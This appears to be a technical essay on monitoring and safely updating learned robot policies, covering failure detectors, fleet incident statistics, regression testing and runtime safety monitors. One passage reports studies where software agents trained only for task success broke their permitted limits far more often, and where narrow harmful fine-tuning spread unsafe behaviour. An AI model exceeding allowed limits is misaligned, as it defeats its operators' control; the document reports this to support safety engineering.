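Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026) split a policy's features into components that they could name, such as "the gripper is about to close", so each alarm comes with an explanation. In simulation, their detector caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successes. On a physical arm that put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, but the main versions weren't clearly better than chance. The explanation named the right failure in only 3 of the 8 stove cases that the researchers could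 score, so a technician should treat it as a hint.

### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose a fleet attempts 100,000 tasks a day and fails at 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the failures and falsely flags 1% of the successful runs would raise 90 real alarms and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900), so about 8% of its 1,089 alarms would be real. None of these studies ran enough trials on a physical robot to demonstrate that combination of detection and false-alarm rates.

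If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the day's alarms take about 36 hours, or full shifts for four or five people. Reviewers who see eleven false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms without properly checking them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

A robot can often respond without a reviewer. An arm like Robin can put a parcel down and try again within seconds, and a person only needs to look if it keeps failing. Stopping is more dangerous for a robotaxi in a traffic lane, where a false alarm does much more harm, and for a humanoid, which falls over if it cuts its power. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) describes a monitor, developed with Siemens, that warns the operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, for instance because it is holding something or standing on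 a slippery floor.

A second, slower check could remove many false alarms before they reach a person. If it kept 95% of the real alarms and removed 90% of the false ones, about 185 alarms would remain, and 46% of them would be real. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Alarms also have to reach a person only when both checks flag a failure, because sounding an alarm when either one does can increase false alarms, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

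Both site staff and the maker's engineers need to review alarms. Site staff can best handle the immediate problem, because they can see the robot and may know, for example, that someone moved a rack that morning. But they see only their own robots, while the engineers can compare confirmed failures from every site and notice, for example, that they all began with the same software version.

Neither group sees the ten failures that the detector missed, which are among the 98,911 runs without an alarm. Someone who watched a random 1,000 of those runs would have about a 10% chance of finding a missed failure. A cheap independent check, such as weighing each parcel further down the line, would probably find more.

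### Failure rates across the fleet

An operator needs a rate to compare one week with another, because a larger fleet has more incidents even if each machine is as safe as before. A rate per operating hour suits faults caused by wear, and a rate per task suits errors in the policy. For example, four incidents in a week when the fleet completes 700,000 tasks is a rate of 5.7 per million tasks.

Serious incidents are too rare to reveal small changes, so it helps to count milder events, such as retries, protective stops and requests for human help, as early warnings. If a fleet averages 400 help requests a week, chance typically moves the count by about 20 (the square root of 400), so a 10% rise to 440 would stand out within a few weeks. A 10% rise in serious incidents, from 4 a week to 4.4, could go unnoticed for years.

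An early-warning indicator has to track the danger itself. A new policy that asks for help less often may be more capable, or it may be attempting picks that it should hand to a person.

A rising average detector score among successful runs may reveal drift before the failure rate rises. Xu and colleagues found that runs that succeeded in an altered scene tended to score higher than ordinary successes, and many were slow or jerky. An operator can also use successful runs to check the conformal limit on false alarms. If the limit is 1% and reviewers find false alarms on 3% of successful runs, the threshold no longer fits the conditions.

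### The cumulative-sum test

Weekly counts vary by chance, so an operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. The cumulative-sum test, a standard method in factory quality control, adds up the excess over several weeks:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of incidents in week *t* and *k* is a reference value between the normal rate and the rate the operator wants to detect. The sum never falls below zero, and the test raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold *h*.

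Suppose a fleet normally has 4 incidents a week and the operator wants to detect a rise to 8. If incidents occur independently, so that weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the best reference value is (8 − 4)/ln(8/4), or about 5.8. In a normal week the test adds 4 and subtracts 5.8, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the rise it grows by an average of 2.2 a week, reaching 8.8 after four weeks and 11.0 after five. If *h* is 10, detection takes about four to five weeks, depending on chance and on whether the sum was already above zero. In five weeks the fleet would have about 40 incidents instead of 20.

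With these settings, false alarms come at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 weeks apart on average, which is almost 20 years. A simpler rule that raised an alarm after any week with 12 or more incidents would have a similar false-alarm rate but would take about nine weeks to detect the rise. Lowering *h* to 5 would cut the cumulative-sum test's delay to about three weeks, but false alarms might then come as often as every 32 weeks.

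If the fleet's working hours change, *k* has to change in proportion, or growth will look like a fault. Operators may also want a separate sum for each combination of hardware, software and area, since a bad update on a tenth of the fleet barely changes the total. With 20 sums, each set to give a false alarm every 20 years, they should expect about one false alarm a year. Each sum would also include fewer incidents, so smaller problems would take longer to detect.

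### What monitoring misses

Some failures look like successes on camera. A robot may place a glass in the right box but crack it, or screw on a cap without quite sealing the bottle. If the people who labelled the training runs mistook such failures for successes, the detector will have learned to do the same.

The operator is unlikely to get any warning of rare situations from the score or the incident rate. In a fleet that completes 100,000 tasks a day, something that happens once in 50 million tasks would occur about once every 500 days, and the operator would have no record of it until the first time.

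Missing data can also hide accidents, because a robot that loses power or its network connection in one may send no report. An operator should therefore compare the robots that reported with the list of robots in service, and find out why any are missing.

The operator learns of many incidents only if someone reports them. A theme park visitor who is knocked by a humanoid may walk away without telling anyone. If staff report half of the incidents, a rise from 4 to 8 a week appears as a rise from 2 to 4. With *k* adjusted to 2.9 and the same threshold, detection takes about nine weeks. If incidents double while the share that staff report halves, the count doesn't change.

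### Crash reports to the US government

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a regulator, also collects incident data on road vehicles. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 requires the companies named in it to report certain crashes. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises.

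According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, an NHTSA order requires a company to report a crash if the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the result was serious enough, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag deployment. NHTSA looks for patterns in the reports that might indicate a defect. AAMVA, the association of American and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, called the order the agency's main structured source of timely, mandatory incident data on these systems.

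The order remains, but it may have become harder to enforce in 2026. Federal agencies need approval to collect information from companies, and US law generally protects companies from penalties for ignoring a collection that lacks approval. NHTSA first gave notice that it would seek to extend its approval. A later NHTSA notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, instead asked for the reinstatement of a "previously approved" collection for three years, which implies that the approval had lapsed.

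The reports count crashes but not the miles driven, so they don't give a crash rate. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus, a fault found in Waymo's cars through field monitoring. The order applies only to public roads, so it doesn't cover a robot arm in a warehouse or a humanoid in a shop. Medical device makers have a broader reporting duty that includes some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

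### Recording inside homes

Engineers usually need a robot's camera footage to find out why it failed. Footage from a warehouse shows mostly shelves and parcels, but footage from a home may show children, medicines, or someone getting dressed. If the fleet in the earlier example worked in homes and sent a video clip with every alarm, reviewers would receive 999 clips a day in which nothing had gone wrong. A high false-alarm rate therefore reduces residents' privacy as well as wasting reviewers' time.

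Such recordings can leak. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that development versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken pictures inside homes, including one of a woman on a toilet, and that these ended up on social media after contract workers received them for labelling.

A robot can keep most of this material on board. SAFE's score takes so little computing that the robot can calculate it locally, and it needs to send only the score, the software version and the outcome. It could hold the last minute of video in memory and delete it unless an alarm sounds. The maker could still run the cumulative-sum test on the numbers it receives, but without video its engineers often couldn't tell a real failure from a false alarm.

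Asking owners to approve each clip before the robot sends it would give them control. But people may be least willing to share recordings of accidents in which they were hurt or embarrassed, and those are often the recordings engineers most need.

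## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

When monitoring reveals a failure, the maker often trains a new policy. Its engineers then have to decide whether the new policy is safer than the one in service. A higher average score isn't enough to show this, because the new policy may still do worse in some situations. After a software release in August 2025, for example, Waymo's cars became more likely to drive past stopped school buses.

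### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the measure for software that classifies images. Suppose a maker tries both versions of a warehouse robot's policy in the same 1,000 situations:

| | New policy right | New policy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy right | 930 | 10 | 940 |
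| Old policy wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

A new policy might raise the success rate from 94% to 97% across 1,000 test situations, halving the number of failures. It does this by correcting 40 of the old policy's failures, but it also fails in 10 situations that the old policy handled, a negative flip rate of 1%. If the 40 corrected failures were dropped parcels and the 10 new ones are collisions with people, the robot has become more dangerous. Engineers therefore have to examine each flip. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn of a related problem on the roads, where total risk can fall while some people face more of it.

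A replacement network can make new errors even when its average accuracy matches the old one's. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a network that were trained on the same images but started from different random numbers. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images only one was right. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5.2% of images.

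Negative flips are harder to count with robots because the same policy can succeed and then fail in the same situation. If a policy had a 95% chance of success in each of 1,000 situations, running it twice would produce about 48 cases where the first run succeeded and the second failed. These would look like negative flips even though the policy had not changed. Engineers need to repeat each suspicious case several times with both versions before they call it a regression.

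Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by penalising the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs. The penalty for each training example was (α + β*c*) × *D*, where *D* is the distance between the two models' outputs and *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The new model therefore has more freedom to change where the old one made mistakes. On one image benchmark, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's total error rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but used about 15 times as many parameters, which would be a heavy load for a robot's onboard computer.

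Developers of language models now use the measure too, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), and some training methods set a maximum flip rate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can also make a model easier to fool with manipulated inputs where the old model was robust, which a test on ordinary inputs would not detect.

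### What retraining can erase

Training a policy on new data can destroy skills it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same numbers in the network support many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can disrupt older skills.

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), researchers taught policies ten simulated tasks, one after another. When they trained only on the newest task, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for GR00T N1.5. Mixing in 20% of the data from each earlier task brought the average loss close to zero for both. With 2% of the old data, the average loss was roughly 10 to 20 points, depending on the benchmark's set of tasks. A little extra training brought back skills that had seemed lost.

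The remedy is therefore fairly simple, but it requires the maker to keep old training data for as long as the fleet works. In homes, residents may want the maker to delete recordings for privacy, even though they are needed to train the next policy. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) explores reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, as another way to add skills, and notes that large pretrained models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

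A policy can also lose general knowledge it had before it learned to control a robot. Many policies start as models that answer questions about images. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after one such model was trained only on robot data, its score on a yes-or-no test about which objects were in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random answers would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

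Researchers disagree about how much it helps to mix ordinary image questions into the robot data. It didn't prevent the loss in *TwinBrainVLA*, but *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) calls it effective. That paper's main objection is that anyone who later fine-tunes the policy has to store and train on the extra data. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to a mismatch between robot recordings and the internet data the model first learned from, and reduce the mismatch by describing movements in words. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead restores lost abilities after training by merging the parameters of two models. These losses could affect safety if, for example, a household robot no longer understood a warning label.

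### Whether retraining weakens safety behaviour

There is little direct evidence on how to test a new robot policy before it replaces the old one. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on 200 simulated household tasks, each with a safety rule separate from the goal, such as not spilling or colliding. A program checked the rule at every step. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke the rule, and the success rate alone would not have shown these violations.

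Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations that obeyed the rules. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched a relevant object in 41% of runs and broke the rule in 54% of those. Afterwards it touched one in 84% of runs and broke the rule in 21% of those. Its violations fell from about 22% of all runs to 18%. For two other policies, the share of all runs with a violation rose after fine-tuning. A policy that seldom touches anything has few chances to break a rule, so a maker should compare violation rates both across all runs and across only the runs in which the policy touched a relevant object.

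Studies of other AI systems give more reason for concern. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested software agents that were permitted to use only certain things. The agents broke these limits in 27.1% of attempts before training and 75.0% after training that rewarded only success at the task. After safety training, the figure was 8.3%, but the agents completed much less work than those trained only on the task. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that training on harmful examples from one narrow subject caused harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. A robot maker is unlikely to train on deliberately harmful examples, so the first study is probably more relevant. For example, a robot rewarded only for speed might learn to pass closer to people.

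The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA as one of the training methods that treat safety as a constraint on the policy. The maker still has to check the trained policy, because it can satisfy the constraint on its training data and violate it elsewhere.

### Replaying recorded incidents

A natural first test is to replay old incidents. Engineers feed the stored sensor readings from each incident to the new policy and check whether it chooses a safe action. This takes little time and endangers nobody. If the policy repeats the original mistake, the engineers can reject it at once.

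A pass on recorded data is weaker evidence, because the recording shows only what happened after the old policy acted. If a new robotaxi policy would have braked a second earlier, the recording can't show whether the car behind would have hit the robotaxi. Engineers can estimate this with a model of how other drivers react, but the answer depends on the model. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty with safety monitors. If a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, someone has to work out whether the braking was necessary.

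Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log counts failures without separating missed hazards from false alarms.

Recorded incidents also become less informative each time engineers use them to choose between policies. Suppose 20 candidate policies are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one candidate will pass. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses this problem by calculating a lower limit on the true improvement from paired results like those in the table of 1,000 situations. The two policies differ there only in the flips, with 40 in favour of the new policy and 10 against. If neither policy were better, a split at least that favourable to the new one would occur about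 once in 80,000 tests, so the result would be convincing even for the best of 20 candidates. It would not measure how dangerous the 10 new failures were.

### Simulators and learned world models

A simulator responds to the new policy's actions, so engineers can see what happens after it brakes early or grips a box differently. They can also repeat situations that would be too dangerous to stage with people. Zhao, Salako and colleagues noted in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance it had driven on public roads.

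A simulator's results are useful only if it resembles the real machine. For walking, the resemblance can be close enough to train demanding movements. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) measured how far simulated data differed from recordings of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, then reduced the difference by adjusting simulator settings that were hard to measure on the robot. Policies trained in the adjusted simulator made the physical robot run at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

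Handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome may depend on a slippery surface or a bag that changes shape. Peng and colleagues found that violations in their simulator only partly matched those on a physical Franka arm, although the physical scenes were only roughly the same as the simulated ones. A maker can check its simulator by running several older policies in it and comparing the results with those policies' service records. If the simulator ranks the policies correctly, it can help choose between new candidates, even if its failure rates are too low. It may still miss a rare failure caused by something the simulation leaves out.

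A learned world model is a simulator that learns from recordings instead of using equations written by engineers. Given camera images and a planned movement, it predicts the images that would follow, and repeating this step produces a simulated run. It can represent cloth or liquids without anyone describing their physics, and the maker can update it with recordings from each site.

A world model trained mostly on the old policy's runs has little data on the actions that make the new policy different. It may also have little data on failures, and could show a gripper holding a glass that would really have slipped. Errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept a learned model as a way to propose changes or supply extra data, but they don't count a change as grounded in physical experience if it rests on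 the model alone. A maker could test a world model on recorded failures left out of its training. If the model predicts success in many of those cases, the maker shouldn't use it to decide whether a policy is safe to release.

### Trials on new and worn robots

Physical trials expose the policy to real friction, delays and sensor noise, but they are slow because someone usually has to reset the scene after each run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers can typically run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting.

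A few trials on one new robot could badly mislead a maker about its fleet, because robots of the same model can differ as much as the two arms that Lee and colleagues compared. The maker could instead test on machines of different ages, including some with loose joints, worn brakes or slightly shifted cameras. It could rent or buy back old machines from customers, which would represent wear better than new robots altered to imitate it.

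The old policy has to be tested on the same worn machines as the new one. If the new policy succeeds in 80% of trials on a worn arm, that might be a regression or a large improvement, depending on how the old policy does on that arm. Engineers should also alternate the two policies, because a robot that runs the old one all morning and the new one all afternoon will have warmer motors during the new policy's trials.

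### How many clean runs are enough

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks for one robot working day and night. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000 runs, and if two fail, to about 63,000.

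As Zhao and colleagues explain, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test this long would have at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. It doesn't mean that the policy has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

For rare accidents, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the rate for American drivers, about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. They calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour (Strigini, 2021). A fleet of 4,488 cars, Waymo's size in November 2026, would need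 about 102 days at that pace. That is far more feasible, but a company that updates its software every few weeks would have replaced the policy before the test ended.

The rule also assumes that each run is an independent test. If engineers run 300 layouts 100 times each, the 30,000 results are partly repetitions, so they support a weaker claim than results from 30,000 different situations would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops methods for this problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that every new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing.

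### Comparing two policies as results arrive

A maker that only needs to know which of two policies is better can often stop testing much sooner. With a conventional statistical test, the engineers must choose the number of trials in advance. If they check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the new policy looks better, they are more likely to mistake a chance result for a real improvement.

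Snyder and colleagues developed a test, called STEP, that allows repeated checking. Engineers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring a winner, such as 5%. They then run each policy once per round and count the successes. After each round, they look up the counts in a table calculated in advance to see whether to stop and choose a winner or continue.

To build the table, STEP divides the 5% risk equally among the rounds. It then calculates how often chance would produce each pair of success counts if the two policies were equally good, in which case declaring either one the winner would be a mistake. It marks as many of these pairs as it can as stopping points without exceeding the risk allowed so far.

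In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues compared an early and a later version of a policy that folded towels with two robot arms, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have identified the better version after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials the researchers had set. In another experiment, two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and STEP could not show which was better. The researchers estimated that they would have needed to allow for up to 500 trials of each.

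An undecided result doesn't show that the policies are equally safe. Before releasing an update, a maker might do better to test whether the new policy could be worse by more than some small margin on each important task. Snyder and colleagues did something similar in simulation by requiring one policy to beat another on each of three tasks, with a 1% risk of error on each. Using STEP, they reached a decision after 392 trials of each policy instead of the planned 1,500.

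STEP records only success or failure, so a dropped sponge counts as much as a broken glass unless the engineers run a separate test for serious failures. Such a test needs many more trials because serious failures are rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, a conventional test at the 5% level needs about 1,800 trials of each policy. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 185,000.

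### Whether the old version's record still counts

No maker can repeat tests of that length for each update. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have used a method called conservative Bayesian inference to work out when a maker is justified in relying on the old version's safe record.

Bayesian inference starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as test results arrive. A complete starting belief would assign a probability to every possible failure rate, but an assessor seldom has grounds for one. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor instead states only a confidence θ that the vehicle meets an ambitious safety goal ε, based on its design and earlier checks, and a lower limit on any achievable failure rate. The method then finds the least favourable starting belief that fits those statements.

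For a test without failures, that belief puts probability θ on the rate ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above *p*, the highest rate the assessor would accept. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

The 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human fatality rate and ε a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, and one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million.

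Now suppose the old version has driven those 69 million miles safely and the maker retrains it. The assessor has confidence φ that the new version is no worse. If φ is 100%, no further miles are needed, but even a small doubt removes much of the benefit of the old record. If φ is 99%, the new version must drive about 19 million clean miles, and if it is 80%, about 170 million. Even 4,488 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about a week to cover the first distance and two months to cover the second.

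In this calculation, more safe driving by the old version can, beyond a certain point, lower confidence in the new one. This happens because the assessor has said only that the new version is probably no worse overall. In the least favourable case, all the remaining doubt is about whether the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not, and a better record for the old version makes that more likely.

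Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with the stronger assumption that, whatever the old version's true failure rate, the new version has probability φ of being no worse. Confidence in the new version then keeps rising with the old version's safe record, but until the new version has driven some miles, that record can't guarantee confidence above φ. In their example, engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action. Unless the engineers have made an error, the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed.

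A retrained policy doesn't fit that description, because it can fail in situations that the old one handled. The experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that this is a serious objection, since even two networks with the same design, data and accuracy made mistakes on different images. A policy that starts from the old parameters and trains briefly on a few new examples should be more like the old one. But it could still be worse, so the maker still needs to justify its value of φ.

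The maker's release history could help set φ. If 5 of its last 100 updates caused a serious regression, a φ above 95% would be hard to justify for the next update. That count leaves out regressions nobody noticed, so the right value of φ could be lower.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the likely range of the old version's failure rates as the starting belief for the new one gives optimistic results, even if the new version is surely better. Suppose the old software was either almost perfect or failed once in 10 runs. An assessor who assumes the same two possibilities for the new software could dismiss the bad one after 100 clean runs. But if the new software's bad possibility is actually one failure in 10,000 runs, 100 clean runs would hardly count against it, even though that rate is better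 than the old one.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) argue that the operator of self-driving cars needs enough confidence in their safety only for the next limited period of driving. Safe driving in that period then supports confidence in a longer one. This is an argument for a staged rollout, in which an update first goes to a small part of the fleet.

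### How Boston Dynamics updated Spot

Boston Dynamics has described one such update from start to finish. Customers use its Spot robot to inspect factories and mines, often on wet floors and stairs. According to *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot's earlier controller took less than a millisecond to calculate dozens of possible steps, then scored them and used the best. Spot averaged hundreds of hours of walking between falls, but when engineers changed the scoring to prevent one kind of fall, they risked causing another.

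Boston Dynamics replaced part of this system with a learned policy. The policy handles the part of walking that engineers found hardest to program, and the existing controller, which predicts the effects of possible movements, still does the rest. The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations with varied stairs, friction and rough ground, rewarding it for following commands without falling or bumping into things.

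The engineers then compared the new policy with the old controller in simulation. They made scenarios gradually harder, for instance by lowering a floor's friction until the robot could no longer cross it. The new policy had to improve in particular scenarios and do no worse in hundreds of others where the old controller worked well. This is close to a search for negative flips, though the company checked performance for each scenario and not for each run.

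After that, engineers tested the policy on an internal fleet of Spots that together walk more than 2,000 hours a week, indoors and outdoors. When a robot fell, they tried to recreate the fall in simulation and added it to either the training or the evaluation scenarios, then retrained the policy and tested it again. After thousands of hours of testing, Boston Dynamics released the policy to customers in Spot's version 4.0, which the company's *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* also describes. The company reports that Spot now falls less often, both in its own fleet and in customers' fleets.

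The internal fleet is large enough to measure how often robots fall. If a robot fell once every 300 hours, the fleet's 2,000 hours of operation a week would include about seven falls. A new policy that halved the rate would reduce falls over four weeks from about 27 to about 13, which is probably enough to notice. The fleet is far too small to measure the rate of serious injuries, because at one per million hours, an injury would occur about once in ten years.

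Engineers can add a fall to the training or evaluation scenarios only if they can reproduce it in simulation, so they may never include falls on surfaces that the simulator models badly. Once they train the policy on a fall, they can no longer use that fall to test whether the policy copes with falls it hasn't practised.

Walking suits this approach well because falls are fairly common and easy to detect, simulators represent walking well, and Spot kept much of its existing controller. A humanoid that prepares food can make many more kinds of mistakes, and many of them don't trigger any sensor.

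### Retraining on fleet data

Spot's policy learned in simulation, with the fleet supplying examples of what to simulate, while Amazon's Robin learned more directly from records of real picks. A large fleet can quickly detect an average improvement as modest as Robin's lead of about 1.5 percentage points over the conventional method. About 3,800 picks with each method would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a fleet that handles 100,000 parcels a day could collect them in about two hours. Those picks would provide very little evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million picks.

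Fleet records show what happened after the actions the old policy chose, but little about the alternatives. If an arm has never gripped a bag by its corner, its records can't show whether that grip would work. When the new policy tries it, neither the training data nor the old policy's safety record covers what the robot is doing. Retraining also passes mistakes in the records on to the new policy. If a failure detector counted cracked glasses as successes, the new policy would learn to handle glasses in the way that cracked them.

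A policy trained on data from robots with joints weakened by wear may learn to push harder, which could be unsafe on a robot with new motors. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording each robot's condition with its data and testing the new policy separately on healthy and worn robots.

Zhou and colleagues recommend judging each version of a policy with tasks that the training process cannot read, train on or change. They also suggest keeping some tasks fixed, so that scores from different versions remain comparable as engineers add new tasks. Over a ten-year service life, engineers will want to train on every recording they have after each serious incident, but they need to hold some back to find out whether the next policy has learned to avoid such incidents or only to handle the recorded ones.

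## Safety functions that stay fixed when the policy changes

Retesting a whole policy after every update is slow, and no test finds every regression. A maker can rely less on those tests by adding a safety function, a separately engineered part that limits harm whatever the policy commands. The safety function passes on, limits or replaces each action the policy outputs. Because it is simple, engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than the policy.

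Fighter aircraft already carry such a system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before a collision avoidance system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. Auto GCAS needed a model of the aircraft and the ground, but not of the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, engineers needn't verify a safety function again each time they change the main controller.

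Evidence about a safety function still depends on the hardware and the operating domain, so changing the gripper may invalidate it. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a system should increase confidence in safety, and that there must still be some confidence in the main controller itself.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers and to update controllers on running systems. It combines an unverified controller (here the learned policy), a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which one drives the motors. The fallback doesn't have to do the policy's job (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). In a warehouse robot, for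 example, it may only need to stop the arm.

Before the robot enters service, engineers work out its recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe from then on. A car heading straight at a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its state isn't recoverable because no fallback could stop it in time.

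The monitor then repeats the same steps many times a second. It reads the robot's position and speed, predicts the state that the policy's proposed action would produce, and checks whether that state is recoverable with some margin. If it is, the action goes to the motors, and if not, the fallback takes over. The margin has to cover whatever can change between checks. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s with ten checks a second travels 20 cm between checks.

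Engineers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, control may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears the robot's motors. The monitor can instead wait for a separate condition, such as a person's confirmation.

The monitor gives no protection if it crashes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run in every control cycle. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran their neural networks under Linux and their safety software in a separate, more predictable environment on the same chip. A thin layer of software kept the two apart. If a network's output is late, the fallback acts instead. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover. The same separation could stop a faulty policy update from overwriting the safety software.

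Simplex can also be too cautious. If engineers can prove recoverability for only a small set of states, the monitor will interrupt the policy in many situations that the policy would have handled well. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and have the system choose among them according to context, which leaves the main controller more freedom. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

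### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the policy alone until the robot nears the limit, and then the fallback takes over completely. A safety filter based on a control barrier function can intervene earlier and more gently. In the standard form, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) set out in *Control Barrier Functions*, engineers define a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter permits an action *u* only if

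*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* would change under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe region, *h* is allowed to fall quickly, but at the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so *h* must not fall at all. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving straight at a shelf. It is *d* metres away, moves at speed *v*, and can brake at no more than *a*. It needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, so *h* = 2*ad* − *v*² is positive as long as it has room. If the robot accelerates at *u* (negative when braking), then *ḣ* = −2*v*(*a* + *u*). With α(*h*) = *h*, the condition becomes

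*u* ≤ (2*ad* − *v*²)/2*v* − *a*

For a robot moving at 2 m/s with brakes that can slow it by 2 m/s², this simplifies to *u* ≤ *d* − 3.

| Distance to the shelf | What the filter permits at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m | Accelerating at up to 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | Holding speed |
| 2 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1 m | Full braking only |

If the policy is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. Making α four times as steep would let the robot hold its speed until it was 1.5 m away, but it would then brake more abruptly.

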